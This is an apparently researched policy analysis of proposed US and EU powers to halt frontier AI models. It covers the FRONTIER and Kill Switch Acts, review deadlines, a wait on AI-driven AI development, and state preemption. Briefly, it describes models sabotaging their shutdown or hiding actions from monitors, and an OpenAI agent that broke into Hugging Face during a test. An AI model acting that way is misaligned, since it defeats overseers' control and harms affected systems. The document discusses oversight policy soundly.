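The company could see the evidence, and the Secretary would have to show that it was adequate. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. After that, a single federal court in Washington could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that usually favours the government.

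The bill's definition of "imminent" is also weak. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition requires the *risk* to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A Secretary could use that wording against almost any model with dangerous abilities. Congress could instead require evidence that the harm was likely to happen before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

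Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended. An evaluator's alarming report would not be enough. However, the definition of loss of control is very broad, since it includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

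Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or switching customers to an earlier version. These options could matter a great deal if a hospital or power company relied on the model. A DHS order would have to be proportionate, but the bill sets no expiry date for it.

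Of all these powers, a kill switch may have the best chance of becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, joins his party's House leadership in January and wants a vote before then. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might attract that much support, but thinks it would be hard to get for a strong general AI law.

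The European Commission already has a wider power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU AI Office can first try to settle the matter through a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the Act sets no 45- or 90-day limit on its measures, but the Commission can remove a model only from the European market.

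None of these powers works well once a developer has published a model's weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions and bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade it, but it could not delete copies from thousands of private computers, so officials who want to stop an open-weight model have to do so before its release.

### When the evaluator runs late

Every review needs a rule for what happens if nobody finishes on time. The bills and proposals differ.

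| Process | Time limit | If time runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI evaluation, OpenAI's blueprint | To be set by law | Developer may release the model |
| NSA review, American AI Security Act | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension | Developer may release the model |
| Provisional order, FRONTIER Act | 45 days | Restriction ends |
| Final order, FRONTIER Act | 90 days, renewable | Restriction ends |
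| Company's appeal to DHS, AI Kill Switch Act | 5 days | Appeal fails and the shutdown continues |

Allowing a model's release by default when the evaluator misses its deadline protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency. It also means that reviews are weakest when the evaluator is busiest, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. Suppose the evaluator misses the deadline for 10 of 40 models a year, and one model in 20 has a serious problem that a review would have found. On average, one model with such a problem would be released unreviewed every two years.

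Developers could also take advantage of this rule. A company that expected a bad result might submit its model when several others were due, then answer the evaluator's questions slowly. Congress could discourage this by not counting the time the evaluator spent waiting for the company.

Delay by default would catch the dangerous model, but it would also hold up the harmless ones. If the 10 late reviews each took an extra month, developers would lose a total of 10 months of sales, almost all on models with no serious problem. Users would have to wait for better medical or security tools. An official who disliked a company could block its model by never finishing the review, and the company would have no finding to challenge in court.

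The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. The American AI Security Act similarly allows one extension, but then lets the developer go ahead. An extension helps if the evaluator needs another week to finish a difficult test. It does little if there are permanently too few evaluators, because next month's models will need testing too.

A better rule would use a short first test to choose the default. If a model was no more capable in dangerous fields than models already on the market, the developer could release it when the time ran out. If it was clearly more capable, the developer could give it only to trusted partners until the evaluator finished or a final limit of perhaps 90 days passed. Once that limit passed, the government would have to go to court or let the release proceed. The first test would miss some dangers, but late reviews would fail less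 often on the models that matter most.

### Models that never leave the company

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test, and at least one of its models was unreleased, so a review before release would have come too late. The Kill Switch Act's exclusions for structured testing and unreleased models would probably have prevented a shutdown order too, as Broadband Breakfast notes. This gap is particularly awkward because Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions the breach as background to the bill.

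Congress could close this gap by covering unreleased models and treating a test as over once a model reaches someone else's computers. DHS could then order a company to stop the model without waiting for a commercial release.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but after the Hugging Face breach, the Commerce Secretary would have had to find that the agent presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The break-in itself was far too small to show that. The Secretary could have argued that a similar escape might reach a hospital or power grid, but would have needed evidence of what the model could do there.

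It is uncertain whether the European power to withdraw a model from the market would be of much use against a model the company never released. Any power over internal models also depends on officials finding out about them. A developer could hide an unreleased model much more easily than a product with millions of users, so officials would need evaluators inside the company and prompt incident reports to use a blocking power.

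### Political misuse

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not discussed how to control the officials with the kill switch. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure. An administration could use the power to block models to punish a critic, help a favoured company or force a developer to drop safeguards that the military dislikes.

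The best reply is that officials already have such powers, with few limits, and a well-written law could restrict those powers. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued for that purpose under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

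Officials could try to avoid this clause by giving another reason for an order. The June 2026 export controls formally concerned foreign access to Anthropic's models. A future Secretary might use the same law without mentioning catastrophe. Congress could prevent this by requiring courts to consider an order's main effect as well as its stated purpose.

The FRONTIER Act's protections would also have been too slow to get Anthropic into court in June. The government lifted those controls after 18 days, well within the 45 days a provisional order could last. Anthropic would have had a right to the evidence and to a hearing, which would have been a real improvement. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, but the Secretary would not have had to publish it, so the public might have learned of it only from the published decision to lift it.

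Anthropic's proposal would also require an agency to treat models of equivalent capability alike. An official who wanted to block one company's model would have to explain why a rival's equally dangerous model could stay on sale. This would make it harder for an administration to single out an enemy, though it would not prevent the administration from being too strict with everyone.

### A wait before AI builds better AI

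*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a new kind of restriction on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which can then build better ones still. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The company could still use the model for safety work during that time.

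Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with its old AI, but only 80 with its latest one. If it has to wait 60 days before using the latest AI, it can do half the work with the old one during the wait and the other half with the latest one in 40 days. The project then takes 100 days, so the wait adds only 20 days because work continues in the meantime.

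Now suppose the latest model could build its successor in 20 days. After the same 60-day wait, it would need another ten days to finish, so the project would take 70 days instead of 20. The rule would slow ordinary progress modestly and a sudden acceleration much more, which is when people would most need time to study the new model.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. In the first example, this wait would cause a delay of less than five days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

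The wait is part of a larger plan. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test models, and regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds. States could adopt stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

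The wait would be difficult to enforce. Lawmakers would have to define "much more capable", and a developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps. The exemption for safety work could also cover a lot of research, since making a model more reliable often makes it more useful. Evaluators would need to see which models the company's researchers were using and what for.

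Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk reports and audits but sees little in the plan to stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one that it takes more seriously. Other critics want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

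David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had explained his objections in more detail in September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that they did not need permission to slow down: "You guys are the frontier." If their unreleased models were frightening, he said, they could simply agree not to build more powerful ones. He added that they already faced enormous liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

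Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and Anthropic has since done so. But his description of Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly is hard to accept, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place on a coding index with the last of them. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Google could overtake them. Liability would help only up to a point, since a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster if the damages exceed its assets.

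A voluntary agreement among the companies could also break competition law. Sacks objects to suspending that law so that they can "form a cartel". In June, Representative Latta of Ohio offered an amendment that would partly suspend it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, companies could coordinate to delay or limit AI development if their only purpose was to reduce security risks and they made a written submission first. This would avoid the need for a new regulator, but the companies would decide how much delay was enough, and any of them could withdraw from the agreement.

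### Delay and Chinese developers

Sacks calls testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued in August that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products, and that China would win if AI developers had to wait that long.

The reviews in the current proposals are much shorter. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a 60-day review would be a serious delay but would not use up the lead. The delays also would not add up from one model to the next, because a developer can train its next model while officials review the current one. If every review takes 60 days, customers always get models 60 days late, but the company's research need not fall further behind each year. Delays would lengthen, however, if the evaluator could not keep up and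 the queue grew.

Amodei's wait is different because it slows the research itself. In the example where each new model takes 100 days instead of 80, an American developer loses 20 days with every generation. If Chinese developers kept moving at the old speed, they would close a six-month gap after about nine generations, or two and a half years. In the faster example, the developer loses 50 days per generation, and the same gap would close in less than nine months. So the wait would shrink an American lead fastest when it was doing the most to slow a dangerous acceleration.

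Amodei would therefore combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. The American lead would stay the same if those controls slowed Chinese developers as much as the wait slowed American ones, but nobody can be sure they would. The agency would need a good estimate of how far behind Chinese developers were, and the power to shorten the wait as well as extend it.

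### Resilience instead of gates

Some critics of blocking powers would put more effort into helping society withstand dangerous AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adopt it more slowly, which would leave time to reform institutions. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

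The strongest reason to prefer resilience is that it works no matter who built the model. A ban on an American model does nothing about a foreign one, a stolen one or an open-weight one that someone has already downloaded. Better detection of new diseases and more secure software would help in every case. Resilience also gives officials less power over individual companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both include resilience in their proposals. OpenAI wants more public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, and in rapid response. Anthropic recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, and warns that these take years to build and cannot be set up in a crisis.

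Public spending is still small in some areas. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in fiscal 2027, only $77 million more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. The proposal includes at least $5 million, roughly 90 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year, for AI-enabled security testing of civilian agencies.

Resilience also has limits. Some open-source maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reported to them in the spring, so finding flaws faster does not guarantee that anyone can fix them in time. Medical stockpiles would not help much if a company lost control of a model that was sabotaging safety research. A regulator that receives an alarming test result still has to decide what to do that week.

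Blocking a model can give defenders time to prepare. If competitors are six to 12 months behind, defenders might have roughly that long before a similar model appears elsewhere. The government would have to use those months to fix software, distribute vaccines or protect power stations. Otherwise it would face the same danger later, from a developer it might have no power to stop.

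## Phasing the rules in alongside state law

Congress can put disclosure, audits and licensed assessors into a single law, but the three can't all start working at the same time. Developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, so a duty to disclose could begin almost immediately. An audit needs a qualified auditor, who needs an agreed way to measure what the company has done. If Congress overrode the state laws before the whole federal system was in place, developers could temporarily have fewer duties than they have now.

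### What has to come first

The Institute for Security and Technology considers disclosure the easiest part of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint to put into practice. Congress could copy the required contents from companies' existing reports, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Whistleblower protection is also fairly easy, because older financial laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act provide tested wording.

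Incident reporting can take much longer to set up. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

Compulsory audits would take the longest to introduce. Very few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, so the government would have to certify more auditors, and the standards for doing so do not yet exist for risks such as loss of control. OpenAI's blueprint partly allows for this delay by making government evaluation compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. The institute objects that the blueprint covers several years of work in single sentences, while the blueprint's plan to displace state law could take effect as soon as Congress voted for it.

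### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Most deadlines in the U.S. House of Representatives bill run from the day it becomes law. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the Commerce Department licensed the first independent verification organization (IVO) a year later.

| Latest date | Step | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2027 | States lose power over disclosure, audits and incident reports; developers must publish a report with each new model | Nothing |
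| 28 August 2027 | Commerce issues rules on frameworks and IVO licences, and opens channels for reports on incidents and internal use | A new Under Secretary, with staff |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers publish frameworks, hire auditors and register | Rules on frameworks; enough competent auditors |
| 1 March 2028 (assumed) | Commerce licenses the first IVO | Licensing rules; a suitable applicant |
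| 1 March 2029 | Very large developers hire an IVO | An IVO with room for new clients |
| About 1 September 2029 | IVOs deliver their first reports | Access to the companies; workable tests |

The August deadline is tight because officials would have only 180 days to publish draft rules, invite comments and respond to them, and the Under Secretary's post does not exist yet. The bill also drops the June draft's yearly funding for CAISI and authorises no money for this work beyond a registration fee.

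Frameworks and auditors are due on the same day, so the first auditors might have almost no record of compliance to examine. The bill sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit. The deadline for hiring an IVO runs from the first licence, so if Commerce never found a suitable applicant, or never looked hard for one, the largest developers would never have to hire an IVO.

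### The gap between state and federal law

Writing about OpenAI's blueprint in June, the institute warned that displacing state laws before the federal system worked would leave developers subject to neither. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem because its preemption clause has no delayed start.

Suppose a developer lost control of a model on 1 June 2027 and somebody was injured. Under present law, the developer would have to report this to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. Under the bill, neither state could require a report, and Commerce might not open its own reporting channel until late August. The developer would have to contact the police only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

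No law would require developers to publish a safety framework until March 2028 either, though most companies would probably leave their existing ones online. If officials met every deadline, the gap would last up to six months for incident reports and up to a year for frameworks. That is shorter than the institute feared, but a serious accident in the first six months might not have to be reported.

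The states might be able to avoid the gap in court. The bill bars them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that SB 53 is not new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause, so a judge might well reject the argument. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive anyway, because the clause covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports.

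The bill would also leave a permanent gap. Its duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but it blocks state rules for every AI developer. A state could not require a company just under that threshold to publish its catastrophic-risk tests, and federal law would not require it either. Congress could fix this by blocking state rules only for developers that have an equivalent federal duty.

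*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, reports that AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes audits, praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could preempt state law one duty at a time, ending state incident reporting when the federal channel opened and state audit rules when federal auditors had finished their first audits.

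Keeping state law in force until the federal system worked would also give developers that dislike oversight a reason to want Commerce to finish. Under the bill as introduced, they benefit whenever Commerce is late. Companies would have to follow two sets of rules for a while, but the state laws are similar enough that this should not be very hard.

### Attempts to block state laws since 2025

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, and has usually offered little to replace their rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

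In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because such development is inherently interstate, but would have let them keep general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

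In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

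EPIC may be right about the law, but pressure can work without a court victory. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any judge ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a safety bill for frontier developers. The White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

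### How much state law to displace

The main proposals differ in which state laws they would displace, and for how long.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 draft | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | At once, with no end date |
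| Trahan's November revision | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Not yet known |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Once a federal framework is in place |
| Amodei's November plan | States could adopt stricter rules | Not specified |

The June draft had the widest reach. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, the draft could have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also displace a California law that requires summaries of training data.

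Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, liked the draft's safety rules but thought its preemption made it worse than no law. He said he would accept a trade in which Congress replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones and left other state laws alone. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that. When it appeared in July, he called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he still wanted changes.

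But the narrower bar would also last longer. The bill as introduced has no time limit, while the bar in the June draft would have expired after three years. Fiefia criticised that limit at a panel in December, objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The draft's federal duties on disclosure and audits would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress would then have had to reconsider the bar and the duties together.

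#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for its plan to copy the state laws and then displace them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that matching state laws can serve as a national standard until Congress acts. Lehane also says that states should not manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

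OpenAI has the order right in principle, because preemption comes after the federal framework is "in place." But if "in place" means that Congress has passed a law, states could lose their rules years before CAISI can do its job. The institute also expects years of lawsuits over which laws address "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress defines the phrase carefully.

The plan gives states little room to improve on each other's laws. Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits, which OpenAI now considers essential. If Illinois had copied California, no state would have an audit law for Congress to adopt.

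Anthropic seems to have become more willing to accept stricter state safety laws. By Hashim's account, its October draft bill would have displaced many state safety laws, while Amodei's November plan would allow states to pass stricter ones.

#### The states' case

In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The legislators warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack other state laws. They also argued that a freeze would prevent states from responding as AI advanced quickly.

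Three states have already passed frontier safety laws, while Congress has passed none. But states have trouble enforcing complicated rules against companies based elsewhere. Bullock points out that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a very thin framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois's law gives officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both frameworks and audits.

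This is a strong reason to have a federal law, but not necessarily to abolish the state ones. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Yet his Utah bill dealt mainly with frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports, which the FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

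### A federal floor

Trahan's revision of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. She has published a summary but not the text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is also writing a testing and disclosure bill that would set minimum standards, and says he would reject one that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

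Sometimes neither of two laws is clearly more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only if somebody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours but also covers incidents without injuries. Congress could solve this by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws. A developer would then report incidents that hurt someone within 24 hours and other covered incidents within 72.

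A federal floor would not by itself close the gap after enactment. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the federal one, so it could be preempted immediately, even if Commerce had no system for receiving developers' reports. The new text would still need to delay preemption until the federal duties could be carried out.

Companies object that a floor could leave them with different rules in every state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one consistent standard. He cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Such conflicts are a real problem because a company can't obey both rules.

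When frontier safety laws differ, a developer can usually comply with both by following the stricter one. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, also meets a 15-day deadline. The strictest large state might set the rule for the whole country, since a company is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each state. People in other states would have had no vote on that rule, which is a fair objection to a federal floor. To reduce this problem, Alan Butler, EPIC's president, would have Congress match the strongest state protections from the start. Courts could then handle direct conflicts as they usually do.

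### The cost of compliance

CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This is the largest number in the debate, but it does not measure the cost of compliance. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, while only three states have frontier safety laws.

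Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates of audit costs are more useful here. The table applies $600,000, their higher figure for a limited audit, to a company that only just qualifies as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It applies $1 million, their minimum for a more thorough audit, to one that only just qualifies as very large.

| Company | Average AI spending a year | Average revenue a year | Yearly audit | Share of spending | Share of revenue |
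| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just qualifies as large | $333 million | $17 million | $600,000 | 0.18% | 3.6% |
| Just qualifies as very large | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $1 million | 0.03% | 0.06% |

These figures exclude the company's staff time, legal advice and any delay to a release, which could cost far more than the auditor's fee. Even so, a company that can spend $333 million a year on AI can afford an audit. The cost is more noticeable for a company that earns very little. The institute compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier.

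Under the bill, developers would pay their own auditors and IVOs and might pass some of the cost on to customers. Taxpayers would pay for most of Commerce's work. The June draft would have let CAISI charge fees to IVOs as well as developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Jay Obernolte's office.

These costs rise little when several states have the same rules, because a developer can publish one framework for all of them. They rise more when states use different definitions or demand different audits. That is the best economic argument for a national standard, and it would get stronger if more states passed differing laws.

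### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it is still in committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Eleven other bills from the June package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The AI Kill Switch Act is also in committee, with only weeks left before all these bills lapse.

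The new majorities improve the chances of a strong bill but not necessarily of a bipartisan one. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Axios expected Democrats to use their own framework if they won the House. Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build better AI, according to Lau and colleagues. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' control of the subject.

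Democrats would still need a few Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both houses to override a veto. Winning President Trump's signature would be much easier than overriding his veto, and preemption is the obvious thing to offer him, since he has asked for a single national standard. A federal floor would not create one, because states could still set stricter rules. Democrats may therefore have to choose between protecting stricter state laws and passing a bill he is more likely to sign.

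If Trump vetoed a bill and Congress could not override him, the state laws would remain. More may follow, because Democrats won full control of six additional state governments in November. Supporters of strict rules therefore have a reason to refuse a weak federal bill. But waiting would leave the federal government without a proper procedure for dangerous models, and Bullock fears that officials would keep improvising, as they did with the June export controls.

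Even if the president signed the bill, its effect would depend partly on the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the IVOs. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. On the timetable above, the largest developers would first have to hire an IVO in March 2029, about six weeks after the next president takes office.
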